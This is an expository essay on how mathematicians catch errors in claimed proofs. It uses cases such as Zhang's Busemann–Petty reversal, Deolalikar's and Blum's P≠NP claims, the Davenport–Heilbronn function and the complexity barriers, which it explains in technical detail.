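In high dimensions the answer is no, although it seems that it should be yes. Keith Ball found the easiest example to follow. In ten dimensions, no central slice of a cube of volume 1 is larger than √2, or about 1.414, while every central slice of a ball of volume 1 is about 1.420. If you shrink the ball very slightly, its slices are still larger than the cube's but its volume is smaller. By the early 1990s, several mathematicians had shown that the answer is no in every dimension from five upwards, and Richard Gardner had shown that it is yes in three.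 That left dimension four, and in 1994 Gaoyong Zhang published a proof in the *Annals* that the answer there is no.

Zhang used Erwin Lutwak's idea of an intersection body. A solid L gives rise to an intersection body whose boundary, in each direction, lies at a distance from the centre equal to the size of L's central slice perpendicular to that direction. Certain limits of these solids also count as intersection bodies. The answer to the Busemann–Petty question is yes in a given dimension exactly when every symmetric convex body in that dimension is an intersection body. A single exception therefore makes the answer no, and Zhang argued that the four-dimensional cube was an exception.

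Checking this independently was hard because it meant inverting an awkward integral transform. Alexander Koldobsky then found another test for intersection bodies, based on the Fourier transform. In 1997 he showed that the four-dimensional cube is an intersection body after all, as Gardner, Koldobsky and Schlumprecht (1999) recount in *An analytic solution to the Busemann-Petty problem on sections of convex bodies*.

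This meant that Koldobsky or Zhang had made a mistake, but it didn't show which. Zhang (1999), in *A positive solution to the Busemann-Petty problem in R4*, said that the mistake was in Lemma 5.1 of his own earlier paper. The error affected only two theorems, and the answer for five or more dimensions still held because another theorem in the same paper also implied it.

Koldobsky's result removed Zhang's exception, but it didn't show that the answer in dimension four was yes, because some other body might have been an exception. Zhang ruled this out by considering parallel slices of a body, writing A(z) for the size of the slice at distance z from the centre. In four dimensions, a body with a smooth boundary is an intersection body if −A″(0)/(16π²) is never negative, whatever the direction of the slices. The central slice of a symmetric convex body is always the largest of the parallel slices,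 so A″(0) can't be positive and the condition holds. Approximation extends the result to symmetric convex bodies without smooth boundaries. Zhang published this proof in the *Annals* five years after publishing the opposite answer there.

Gardner and his colleagues then explained why the answer changes after dimension four. In n dimensions, the corresponding condition depends on derivatives of A up to order n − 2. Convexity controls the second derivative but not the higher ones, so convexity is enough in dimension four but not in dimension five. The corrected answer fits a pattern covering every dimension, which is further reason to trust it.

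Duchin, in *Failure Modes for Proofs*, uses this case to illustrate her impression that counterexamples and consequences discredit theorems much more often than errors found in the proof do. She may well be right, but she gives only a couple of cases and no count. Testing a theorem on a special case requires an independent way to work out that case. Zhang's error stood for three years because nobody had one.

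### De Branges's positivity conditions

In 1986 Louis de Branges, who had recently become famous for proving the Bieberbach conjecture in complex analysis, proposed an approach to the Riemann hypothesis. It uses the function ξ(s) to construct an infinite-dimensional space of functions. This ξ(s) is ζ(s) multiplied by standard factors so that its zeros are exactly the nontrivial zeros of zeta. De Branges showed that the Riemann hypothesis would follow if the functions in the space satisfied a positivity condition. Roughly, whenever shifting a function F by i gives another function in the space, the inner product of F with the shifted function must have a nonnegative real part.

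Nobody can check infinitely many functions one by one, so Conrey and Li (2000), in *A Note on Some Positivity Conditions Related to Zeta and L-Functions*, tested a consequence that needs only one number for each zero. If the condition holds, the real part of −ξ′(ρ)ξ(1 + ρ) must be at least 0 at every nontrivial zero ρ. They computed this real part at the 34th zero, approximately ½ + 111.03i, and got about −5.4 × 10⁻⁶⁹, so the condition fails.

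The number is that small because the function ξ shrinks exponentially as one moves up the line of zeros, which makes both factors tiny at that height. It is not a rounding error, because a computer only needs to get the leading digits of each factor right to determine the sign.

A second condition of de Branges's would also imply the Riemann hypothesis. It requires the ratio ξ(s)/ξ(s + 1) to have a non-negative real part wherever the real part of s is greater than ½. Conrey and Li found that the ratio's real part is about −0.00013 at s = 1 + 282i, so the condition fails. After Peter Sarnak saw their manuscript, he proved this without computation. He used the fact that the values of log ζ(s), for s with real part between ½ and 2, come arbitrarily close to every complex number. This implies that the ratio has an angle between 90 and 180 degrees for some s, which makes its real part negative.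 The same argument works for the whole family of functions in the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

These results don't count against the Riemann hypothesis. De Branges correctly proved that the conditions imply it. In Tao's chain from A to E, the intermediate statement C does imply E, but C is false. Any manuscript that claims to establish either condition for ξ must therefore contain an error before that point, and a referee can know this without reading the proof. A proof that uses de Branges's spaces in some other way is unaffected. Conrey and Li suggest only that the conditions may be too strong for these functions.

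### Results that follow too easily

Sometimes the first sign of an error comes after publication, when other people use the theorem and find that they can solve hard problems in a few lines. Olga Kosheleva and Vladik Kreinovich discuss this rule of thumb in *If Subsequent Results Are Too Easy to Obtain, the Proof Most Probably Has Errors* (University of Texas at El Paso, *CS Technical Reports*, 2024). They describe it as something mathematicians have learned from experience, propose using it to choose which proofs to check more closely, and try to explain why it works.

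One possible reason is that a false theorem contradicts something true, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Nobody sets out to exploit this, but a false theorem still lets people who use it in good faith bypass real obstacles. Suppose a journal published the false bound of C log p on prime gaps. Legendre's conjecture would follow almost immediately for all large numbers, since the distance from n² to (n + 1)² is 2n + 1, which is far more than any constant times log n. The bound would also settle almost every other question about whether short intervals contain a prime. Someone who notices that the same lemma solves problems of very different difficulty should start to wonder whether it is true.

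However, true theorems can have this effect too. Mathematicians spent more than a century proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and all of them became unconditional on the day of Alpöge's proof. That was no reason to doubt the proof, because people had worked out those consequences in advance, found them plausible, and never managed to derive a contradiction from them. The rule is more informative when the easy results are unexpected, or when experts had reasons to think they were false. The best next step is then to try to derive something known to be false, which would refute the claimed theorem.

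### False theorems that pass

Pólya's remark that a true consequence makes a conjecture more credible has an exact form. If A implies B and a reader learns that B is true, the probability she gives to A should rise from P(A) to P(A)/P(B). If she gives a claimed theorem a probability of 0.3, confirming a consequence she already thought 90% likely raises it only to 0.33, while confirming one she thought 50% likely raises it to 0.6. One test that the theorem could easily have failed is therefore much more useful than many safe tests.

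False claims often pass numerical tests. The largest gap between consecutive primes below 4 × 10¹⁸ is 1,476, which is about 35 log p, where p is the smaller prime. A claimed bound of 100 log p would pass a check of every prime in that range, although Westzynthius's theorem shows that it is false. Conrey and Li's examples are also easy to miss. For another function in the same family as ζ, they report a failure of the second condition at a height of 8,714.2. Brent's false identity can also look correct at some values of s. Its two sides differ by about 0.007 at s = 2 but by less than 10⁻¹⁴ at s = 10, because the terms it leaves out become so small.

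Brent's own work contains two more examples. In 1976 he published an analysis of an algorithm for finding greatest common divisors, and a formula in it was missing a term. He had checked the formula on a computer that worked to about eight decimal places, but the missing term was smaller than 10⁻¹¹, and nobody noticed the mistake for 21 years. A check of extreme cases would have caught it without a computer, because the true function becomes infinite at −½, −¼, −⅛ and so on, whereas the formula has a singularity only at 0.

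A few years later, Brent and H. T. Kung conjectured how many different numbers appear in an N × N multiplication table. A formula based on their conjecture matched the true count to within 1% for each power of two from N = 2⁵ to N = 2¹⁷. Then Paul Erdős wrote to say that the conjecture contradicted a theorem he had published in Russian in 1960. The conjecture was false, but the conjectured and true growth rates are so similar that the difference doesn't show in tables of this size. Erdős's 1960 proof was also wrong, because it applied a known result outside the range where that result holds. He and András Sárközy published a corrected proof in 1980.

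None of these tests can catch a bad proof of a true theorem, such as Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. Allender writes that critics often face such proofs, but Xu and Zhou's claim was strong enough for a known algorithm to refute it. An author who claims only that P and NP differ gives critics no such special case to test.

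## Testing the method where it ought to fail

A critic who cannot refute a theorem can still test the argument for it by applying the same reasoning to a different problem where the conclusion is known to be false. If the reasoning works just as well there, it must contain a mistake, even if the original theorem is true.

The number theorist Serge Lang is supposed to have used this test over the telephone. The story comes from a reader's comment on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog post *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (2010). A former student of Lang's, by then a young professor at Berkeley, called him to say that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Lang asked exactly which properties of the zeta function the proof used. After hearing the list, he replied that there must be a bug, because another function had all of those properties and violated the hypothesis.

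The commenter had this from the professor himself and doesn't name the other function, but the procedure is clear enough to write out:

1. Reduce the proof to an outline of its main claims, and note how each one leads to the next.
2. List every property of the object (the zeta function, say, or the satisfiability problem) that these steps use.
3. Find another object that has all the properties on the list but for which the conclusion is false.
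4. Go through the outline again with the new object in place of the old one.

If every step still holds, the proof is wrong. If some step breaks down, the list was incomplete and the objection fails, but the critic has learned which property the proof depends on. She can then focus on whether the author uses it correctly.

Lipton has always used this test on his own attempted proofs and has rejected many of them as a result. He also becomes suspicious when a slight variation of his argument would settle a hard open problem, because he doesn't believe his method is that strong.

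### Hypotheses that the proof never uses

The critic often gets her second problem by dropping one of the theorem's hypotheses, such as n > 2 in Fermat's Last Theorem, which Tao also uses as an example. To pass this test, a proof needs a step that is true for n > 2 and false for n = 2, not just the words "let n > 2" on the first page.

The proof that Wiles completed has such a step. The argument covers exponents p that are primes from 5 upwards, since earlier mathematicians had settled the other cases. It uses a supposed solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ to form the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Points on such a curve can be added, and the proof uses the points that give zero when p copies of them are added together. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers must mix these points so thoroughly that no smaller group of them stays together. For p = 2, the points other than zero are (0, 0), (a², 0) and (−b²,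 0). Their coordinates are whole numbers, so the symmetries leave each point where it is, and the argument fails at this step.

An unused hypothesis reveals an error in the proof only if the theorem is false without it. If the theorem is still true, the author has simply proved more than she claimed.

Even then the error may be easy to repair. In an imaginary example of Lipton's, Alice writes a proof that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie symmetrically about the line with real part ½, and uses this lemma to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Then she notices that her proof of the lemma never uses the assumption that the zeros are nontrivial. It would therefore also apply to the trivial zero at −2, making its mirror image, 3, a zero too. But ζ(3) is about 1.2, so the proof is wrong. Several readers pointed out that the lemma is still true, and that the standard proof treats the trivial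 zeros separately, using their connection with the gamma function. Alice only has to replace her proof of the lemma, and this test gives no reason to doubt the rest of her argument.

### Easy versions of satisfiability

Anyone who wants to test a claimed proof that P and NP differ can try its method on similar problems already known to be in P. Computer scientists usually write a satisfiability problem as a list of clauses, each of which joins some variables or their negations with "or". A satisfying assignment makes every clause true. In k-SAT, each clause contains k variables. 3SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and, like satisfiability in general, is as hard as any problem in NP. 2SAT looks almost the same, but it is in P.

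Suppose an author reasons as follows. A 3SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. To be sure that none of them satisfies the formula, a method has to rule out each one, which takes at least one step each. So 3SAT takes at least 2ⁿ steps, and P and NP differ.

Nothing in this argument depends on the clauses having three variables, so it would also show that 2SAT takes 2ⁿ steps. In fact there are methods for 2SAT whose running time is proportional to the length of the formula. They use the fact that "x or y" means the same as "if x is false, then y is true". Consider these five clauses:

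- x or y
- not-y or z
- x or not-z
- not-x or w
- not-x or not-w

If x is false, the first clause makes y true, the second makes z true, and the third makes x true, which is a contradiction. If x is true, the last two clauses make w both true and false. These two short chains of reasoning rule out all 16 assignments of the four variables. Adding a hundred more variables would multiply the number of assignments by about 10³⁰ without making the chains any longer.

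The comparison also shows that the argument wrongly assumes a method must rule out the assignments one at a time. A clause with three variables forces z to be true only when x and y are both false, so these chains of implications tend to stop early. A real proof would have to turn that difference into a lower bound for every possible method.

The toy argument resembles real submissions. A commenter on *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, a 2008 post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, had reviewed papers claiming that P and NP differ, and typically found behind the strange notation some version of "there are exponentially many solutions, and ruling out each one takes time".

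XORSAT is a harder test. Each of its constraints fixes whether the number of true variables in some group is odd or even. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one constraint might be that x + y + z is odd, and another that y + z + w is even. Adding the two gives a simpler one, that x + w is odd. Repeating this systematically is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, and it takes about n³ steps. Somebody who didn't know about Gaussian elimination would have little reason to think XORSAT easier than 3SAT.

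The first sign in Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* is that the author can't immediately explain why the proof fails for 2SAT and XORSAT. Aaronson takes such a proof to be wrong, and he is "pretty sure" that every attempt he has seen failed this check, though this is an expert's recollection rather than a count. An author's failure to answer at once is also weaker evidence than a parallel argument that someone has written out.

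### Deolalikar's proof

On Friday 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a mathematician at HP Labs, emailed other researchers a manuscript of about a hundred pages in which he claimed to prove that P and NP differ. Lipton wrote about it on his blog that Sunday, and for the next week complexity theorists, logicians, physicists and two Fields medallists, Tao and Timothy Gowers, examined it in the comments and on a shared wiki.

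One of the two subjects the proof combined was finite model theory, which studies what logical formulas can express about finite objects. Some formulas define a set by repetition. For example, the set might start with one town and grow by adding every town with a direct road to a town already in it, until there is nothing new to add. Lipton explained in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP* (2010) that when the objects come in a fixed order, formulas of this type express exactly the problems in P.

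So if P equalled NP, a formula of this type would solve k-SAT. Deolalikar claimed that such a formula works locally, meaning that an object's near neighbours alone determine whether the formula adds it at a given stage. He concluded that the solutions it generates must have a fairly simple description, with at most about 2^((log n)^c) "independent parameters" for some constant c.

The other subject was the statistical physics of random formulas. As one adds random clauses to a k-SAT formula, for large enough k, its solutions break up into exponentially many clusters. Moving between clusters means changing a constant fraction of the variables, and within a cluster many variables are frozen at a single value. *purported proof that P != NP*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, includes Deolalikar's synopsis of this part. He argued that for k = 9 and above these solutions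 need more parameters than a local formula can supply, and that this gives the contradiction.

The complexity theorists Avi Wigderson and Ryan Williams asked how the proof distinguished k-SAT from 2SAT. Cristopher Moore, who works on random satisfiability, raised a more damaging question in a comment under Lipton and Regan's *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (2010). He explained that the solutions of random XORSAT also form exponentially many distant clusters, and that mathematicians had proved exactly when this happens, which they had not done for k-SAT.

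| Problem | In P? | Solutions of random instances |
|---|---|---|
| 2SAT | Yes, in linear time | Never reach the clustered phase, according to Deolalikar |
| XORSAT | Yes, by Gaussian elimination | Exponentially many distant clusters |
| k-SAT for large k | No polynomial-time method known | Exponentially many distant clusters |

If the clusters made k-SAT hard, they would make XORSAT hard too. Deolalikar had anticipated this objection in a remark in his manuscript, which excluded XORSAT on the ground that what matters is the number of independent parameters. On 11 August he expanded on this in a reply that Lipton published. The proof, he wrote, needs a solution space that is "sufficiently hard to describe". XORSAT doesn't have one, because its constraints are linear equations and a few solutions determine all the others. 2SAT doesn't either, because it never enters the clustered phase.

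This reply points to a real difference. Dimitris Achlioptas, who had proved theorems about the clusters, agreed that they are linearly related in XORSAT and that there is no reason to expect the same in k-SAT. But he added, in a comment under Lipton's *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP* (2010), that as far as he knew nobody had proved anything about how the k-SAT clusters are placed. Deolalikar needed a theorem about this. We know that XORSAT's solutions have a short description because we know Gaussian elimination. If an equally clever method exists for k-SAT but nobody has found it, k-SAT's solutions might have a short description too. One commenter concluded that Deolalikar was implicitly assuming what he was trying to prove, that k-SAT is not in P.

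Another commenter thought this went too far, arguing that Deolalikar would have his contradiction if he used a single definition of "parameter" to prove both that polynomial-time methods can produce only a few parameters and that k-SAT needs many. The commenter was right, but Deolalikar gave no such definition. The physicist Lenka Zdeborová, who researched these clusters, said she had no idea what he meant by the number of parameters. She noted that in one obvious sense the formula itself describes all its solutions, using only a number of parameters proportional to n.

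Someone else proposed getting around XORSAT by removing the easy satisfiability problems first and applying the proof to the rest. A theorem by Thomas Schaefer divides a large family of these problems into easy and NP-complete ones. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo answered that this gets the logic backwards, because a proof that P and NP differ must itself distinguish the easy problems from the hard ones. If the notion of a simple description can't do that, the proof needs something more. He had already asked for a clearly stated lemma listing the properties that make a problem hard, so that readers could check that random linear equations lack them.

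Williams also had a more general reason for doubt, because complicated solutions and computational difficulty can each occur without the other. XORSAT has complicated solutions but is easy to solve. Conversely, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had shown how to add random XOR constraints to a satisfiable formula so that, with reasonable probability, exactly one solution remains. A single solution has no clusters, yet finding it is essentially as hard as solving the original problem. A commenter objected that Deolalikar only needed complicated solutions to be sufficient for hardness, not necessary. Williams accepted that his objections weren't rigorous, because he hadn't identified where the proof failed.

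On 12 August Neil Immerman, a leading expert on finite model theory, pointed to two flaws in a letter that Lipton published in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (2010). Both concern the claim that the formulas work locally. If a formula can compare any two objects in the fixed order, every object counts as next to every other, and "local" means nothing. Deolalikar therefore gave the formulas only the links from each object to the next, and assumed that no stage of the computation would depend on the rest of the order. But a formula can rebuild the whole order from these links in about log n stages, because the distance it covers doubles at each stage.

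The second flaw is that Deolalikar's analysis covered only sets of single objects, whereas many computations in P build up sets of pairs or triples. He treated each pair or triple as a new single object. This is valid if the formula can still use links between each new object and the objects it contains, but those links again put everything within a few steps of everything else. Deolalikar left them out, and without them the formulas no longer capture all of P.

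So even if the rest of the proof worked, it would only have separated NP from something weaker than P. Anuj Dawar, another finite model theorist, had raised the first flaw the day before. He now added that formulas with both of Deolalikar's restrictions can express 2SAT but can't express XORSAT, or even whether a set has an even number of members. This explains why XORSAT was the better test. The parallel argument may be sound when it concludes that no formula *of the restricted kind* solves XORSAT. Its only mistake is then to treat those formulas as if they covered everything in P, which is also a mistake in the original argument. The problem Moore raised was at least partly a result of the errors Immerman located, as a commenter on Lipton's blog pointed out at the time, although Aaronson lists the clusters and Immerman's flaws as two separate reasons the proof failed.

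The case gives little support to the idea that global objections come first. Both kinds of objection had appeared by Monday 9 August. Lipton and Regan's summary from that day lists Paul Christiano's doubt about how the manuscript handled pairs and triples. Experts in finite model theory took three more days to trace that doubt to a definite error. The XORSAT objection was easier for outsiders to understand, and raising it required no knowledge of finite model theory.

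Deolalikar never conceded. Aaronson, who had publicly bet against the proof, complained in MIT News' *3 questions* of a "moving target", because Deolalikar kept promising to deal with each objection in the next draft. By mid-September Deolalikar had written on his web page that he had fixed all the issues in a revised manuscript. Eleven months later, a reader of Lipton's *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* (2011) suggested treating Deolalikar's refusal to circulate that manuscript as a withdrawal.

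### Blum's proof and the Tardos function

In August 2017 Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, posted another claimed proof that P and NP differ. It faced a similar objection, but this one was much harder to dispute because the method the proof extended had a short, explicit list of ingredients.

Blum worked with circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so a problem in NP that needs larger circuits would show that P and NP differ. Nobody had been able to prove this for general circuits, but in 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, need more than polynomial size to solve the clique problem. That problem is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all joined to one another. Blum claimed that a later version of Razborov's method also works for circuits with NOT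 gates.

The method tests a circuit on only two kinds of network:

- **Networks that should get a "yes".** They consist of k points all joined to one another, with no other links.
- **Networks that should get a "no".** Their points fall into k − 1 groups, and two points are joined exactly when they are in different groups. Any k points must include two from the same group, so there is no clique of size k.

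The method shows that a small monotone circuit gives the wrong answer on many of these networks. The only facts it uses about clique are the correct answers on them and that adding a link never changes a "yes" to a "no".

In 1988 Éva Tardos described another function that satisfies all of this and is in P. She used a quantity introduced by László Lovász, which a computer can approximate as closely as necessary in polynomial time. In the form she needed, it is at least the size of the largest clique and at most the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. It is therefore at least k for the first kind of network and at most k − 1 for the second, where one colour per group is enough. A function that outputs "yes" when a suitable approximation of this quantity is above a cutoff between k − 1 and k gets every test network right.

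Razborov's method therefore shows, correctly, that the Tardos function has no small monotone circuits. If Blum's extension were valid, the function would also have no small circuits with NOT gates. But it does have such circuits, because it is in P. Readers raised this objection online within days, and Blum withdrew the paper before the end of the month, saying that the proof was wrong.

### Friedland's approach to graph isomorphism

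The same test works on claims that a problem is easy. The graph isomorphism problem is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. In January 2008 Aaronson's readers asked him about a preprint in which Shmuel Friedland claimed to solve it in polynomial time. Three commenters told him that the paper looked good, but Friedland soon retracted the claim because of a bug. Aaronson then linked to an argument that Friedland's approach, if sound, would have implied that P equals NP.

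One of his readers thought this meant that any fast method for graph isomorphism would have that consequence. It wouldn't, and there is strong evidence that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. The objection was only to Friedland's approach, which would have solved much harder problems as well. An obvious related problem to try in such cases is whether one network contains a copy of another. That problem is NP-complete, so an author with a fast method for graph isomorphism should be able to explain why it doesn't also find copies inside larger networks.

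This parallel is weaker than the one with the Tardos function. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the consequence was strongly believed, but not known, to be false. A reader who believed that P equals NP would have had no reason to object.

### The Davenport–Heilbronn function

For the Riemann hypothesis, the usual second object is a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn published in 1936. Like the zeta function, it is a sum of multiples of 1/nˢ. For zeta all the multiples are 1. Here they repeat with period five:

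1, κ, −κ, −1, 0, 1, κ, −κ, −1, 0, …

where κ is about 0.284. The number κ is chosen so that the function satisfies a functional equation, which ties its value at s to its value at 1 − s, much as the zeta function's does. Yet it has zeros off the line with real part ½, for example near 0.81 + 85.70i.

The function has no Euler product, meaning that it can't be written as a product with one factor for each prime. If it had one, the multiple for n = 6 would equal the multiple for 2 times the multiple for 3, which is −κ², or about −0.08. The multiple for n = 6 is actually 1.

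Number theorists already have a property list to use with this function. *An Explicit Entire Function of Order One with All Zeros* (2026) gives the five conditions by which Atle Selberg defined a broad class of functions like zeta:

- It is a sum of multiples of 1/nˢ.
- It extends to the rest of the complex plane.
- It satisfies a functional equation.
- Its multiples grow slowly.
- It has an Euler product.

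The Davenport–Heilbronn function meets the first four conditions, so any argument for the Riemann hypothesis that uses only these four is wrong. Conrey's *An Example to Keep in Mind When Studying L-Functions* gives a more extreme case, a function that also has a functional equation and no Euler product. He conjectures that it has no zeros on the line where the Riemann hypothesis would put them.

A manuscript that never mentions the Euler product may still be correct. The author might use another property of zeta that the Davenport–Heilbronn function lacks, or use the Euler product without naming it, for example through a formula about primes. The critic still has to carry out the fourth step and check that each part of the argument still holds for the Davenport–Heilbronn function.

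Alpöge's proof shows how an argument can pass this test. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, deduces the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers (numbers such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9). Sums of this kind come from the Euler product. For the Davenport–Heilbronn function, the standard calculation that produces them from ζ gives a sum with a large term at 6, which isn't a prime power, so the argument doesn't carry over in any obvious way.

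The Davenport–Heilbronn function provides a closer check. It is a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that do have Euler products. Alpöge proved the corresponding hypothesis for these as well, so all their nontrivial zeros lie on the line, but the combination has nontrivial zeros off it. If the method had still worked for the combination, it would have proved a false statement.

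### Whether it is the same argument

These objections are weakest at the fourth step, because a critic rarely writes out the parallel argument in full, particularly if the original is a hundred pages long and unclear. She says that the same reasoning would apply, and the author can answer that it wouldn't. Blum's critics could settle the question because anyone can check the two facts that Razborov's method uses. Neither Deolalikar nor his critics could say exactly what a parameter was, so the critics couldn't settle the question in his case.

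The commenter who reviewed papers on P and NP once told an author that his proof would also show that 2SAT takes exponential time. The author replied that his proof relied on a lemma saying that a method must spend some time on each of exponentially many possible solutions, and that this lemma is false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm.

The commenter tells this as a joke, but the author is right that a proof can't be carried over to another problem if one of its lemmas is false there. However, the author must also prove the lemma. If that proof never uses the third variable in each clause, it also proves the lemma for 2SAT, where he admits it is false. So the critic can apply the same test to the lemma. An adequate reply would identify the line in the lemma's proof that fails for 2SAT and explain why it holds for 3SAT, without assuming that 3SAT is hard.

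A similar dispute began when Allender and Williams objected that Xu and Zhou's proof only considers algorithms that work in one particular way. A defender of the paper replied that worrying about other algorithms is like saying that aliens could exist. Allender answered with a parallel argument about linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. In the 1970s practitioners had decades of experience with variants of one method, the simplex algorithm, and all the known variants could take more than polynomial time. They could have used the defender's reasoning to conclude that linear programming is not in P, but Leonid Khachiyan then found a polynomial-time method of a completely different kind.

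Another commenter rejected the comparison because linear programming has algebraic structure, whereas constraint satisfaction, Xu and Zhou's problem, is combinatorial. This difference would matter if the proof used it to show that no other kind of algorithm can exist, but pointing it out doesn't fix the gap in the proof. The distinction is also unreliable, because XORSAT is a constraint satisfaction problem that Gaussian elimination solves by algebra.

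## Known limits of methods, and methods that look too weak

The critics of Deolalikar and Blum had to find a second problem and check that the argument carried over to it. Later critics can skip most of this work if a barrier is known. A barrier is a theorem that a class of methods cannot settle a given problem, usually because any proof by those methods would also prove something false about another problem. The critic only has to decide whether a paper's method belongs to that class.

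Authors also make such claims informally, for example by remarking that their methods won't extend any further, as the computer scientist Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Such remarks are only opinions, but P versus NP has three barriers that are theorems, the oldest of which is relativization.

### Relativization

An oracle for a set A is an imaginary device that answers, in a single step, whether a given string is in A. The set can be anything, including one that no real computer could decide quickly. Pᴬ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it may ask the oracle questions. NPᴬ is the class of problems whose certificates such a program can check.

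In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that there is an oracle A for which Pᴬ = NPᴬ and an oracle B for which Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ.

A can be any of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is deciding who wins a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other false. Every problem in PSPACE translates quickly into a question about this game, so Pᴬ contains all of PSPACE. NPᴬ contains nothing more, because a computer with polynomial memory can try the certificates one after another, reusing the same memory each time. Whenever the checking program would query the oracle, the computer can work out the answer itself, again with polynomial memory. Both classes therefore equal PSPACE.

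They built B one string at a time, to defeat every polynomial-time program. The problem is to decide, given a row of n ones, whether B contains any string of length n. It is in NPᴮ, because the string itself is a certificate and checking it takes one question. Now list all the polynomial-time programs and deal with each in turn:

1. Choose a length n greater than that of any string that has come up so far, and large enough that the program has no time to ask about all 2ⁿ strings of length n.
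2. Run the program on n ones, and answer "no" whenever it asks about a string whose status is still undecided.
3. If the program concludes that B contains a string of length n, leave all of them out. If it concludes that B contains none, put in one that it never asked about.

Each program is wrong for at least one n, so none solves the problem. This technique of building something that disagrees with every item on a list is called diagonalization.

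A proof relativizes if all its steps remain valid when every program in it gets the same oracle. There is an oracle A for which Pᴬ = NPᴬ, and an oracle B for which Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ, which is false, and a relativizing proof that P = NP would fail in the same way with B. So a correct proof in either direction must have a step that fails for some oracle.

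Many standard arguments have no such step, because they run a program and use its answer without examining how it works. If the program queries an oracle, the argument passes the query on. The toy argument about ruling out 2ⁿ assignments one at a time also relativizes. With oracle A there are still exponentially many possible certificates, so the same reasoning would show that Pᴬ and NPᴬ differ. That conclusion is false, because a program can cover all the certificates with a single query to A. The commenter on Aaronson's 2008 post who kept seeing this argument in submitted papers wrote that it typically fails both tests.

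A critic can easily misuse the barrier, because a true statement may still fail for some oracle. IP is the class of problems where an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a randomised polynomial-time checker by exchanging messages with it. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on others' work, proved that IP equals PSPACE. Since PSPACE contains BQP, the problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time, IP contains BQP too. Yet Adam Bouland and colleagues have constructed an oracle for which it doesn't, as Lance Fortnow, Gasarch's co-blogger, reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). It would be a mistake to cite that oracle as a reason to reject the theorem. A critic has to show that the paper's *argument* relativizes, not just that its conclusion fails for some oracle.

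### Algebrization and natural proofs

The proof that IP equals PSPACE avoids the relativization barrier by turning formulas into polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The checker can then evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, which makes it much harder for the prover to cheat. This step fails with an ordinary oracle, which only answers questions about strings of zeros and ones.

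In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this trick isn't enough for P versus NP. They considered oracles that also give the values of a polynomial agreeing with the original oracle on zeros and ones. The known proofs of the IP type still work when programs can use these stronger oracles, and they said that such proofs "algebrize". They then found oracles of this kind for which an algebrizing proof of P ≠ NP, or of P = NP, would give a false result.

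The third barrier applies to proofs that some problem has no small circuits. An author typically finds a property that no function with small circuits has, then proves that the problem has it. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof *natural* if a reasonable share of all functions have the property and a computer can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table of values. They showed in the 1990s that such a test could distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which small circuits can compute but which are supposed to look random. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, as cryptographers believe, then no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

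Relativization and algebrization are unconditional, but an objection based on natural proofs is only as good as this belief about cryptography.

### Tao's averaged Navier–Stokes equation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether it can "blow up", meaning that the velocity becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. One can write the equations as

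∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u)

where u is the velocity, Δu is the smoothing effect of viscosity, and B(u, u) covers the way the fluid carries itself along, including the effect of pressure.

Many attempts to prove smoothness relied on the facts that B conserves energy and obeys certain upper bounds on its size. But energy restricts a flow less at small scales. Given any flow, there is another that is half as wide, moves twice as fast and finishes in a quarter of the time. Its speed squared is 4 times as large and its volume is an eighth as large, so it needs only half the energy. Conservation of energy therefore doesn't stop a flow from turning into a half-size copy of itself, then a quarter-size copy, and so on. If the first stage takes one unit of time, the total is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, so infinitely many copies could appear in a finite time.

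In 2014, Tao turned this difficulty into a barrier by replacing B with an average of rotated, rescaled and otherwise slightly altered versions of it. The averaged term still conserves energy and obeys the same kinds of upper bounds. He chose the average so that the flow passes its energy abruptly from each scale to the next smaller one, and proved that some flows that start smooth then blow up in finite time.

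So a proof of smoothness that used only those two facts would also apply to the averaged equation, where its conclusion is false. A correct proof of smoothness must use some finer feature of B that the averaging destroys. The barrier doesn't restrict proofs that flows blow up.

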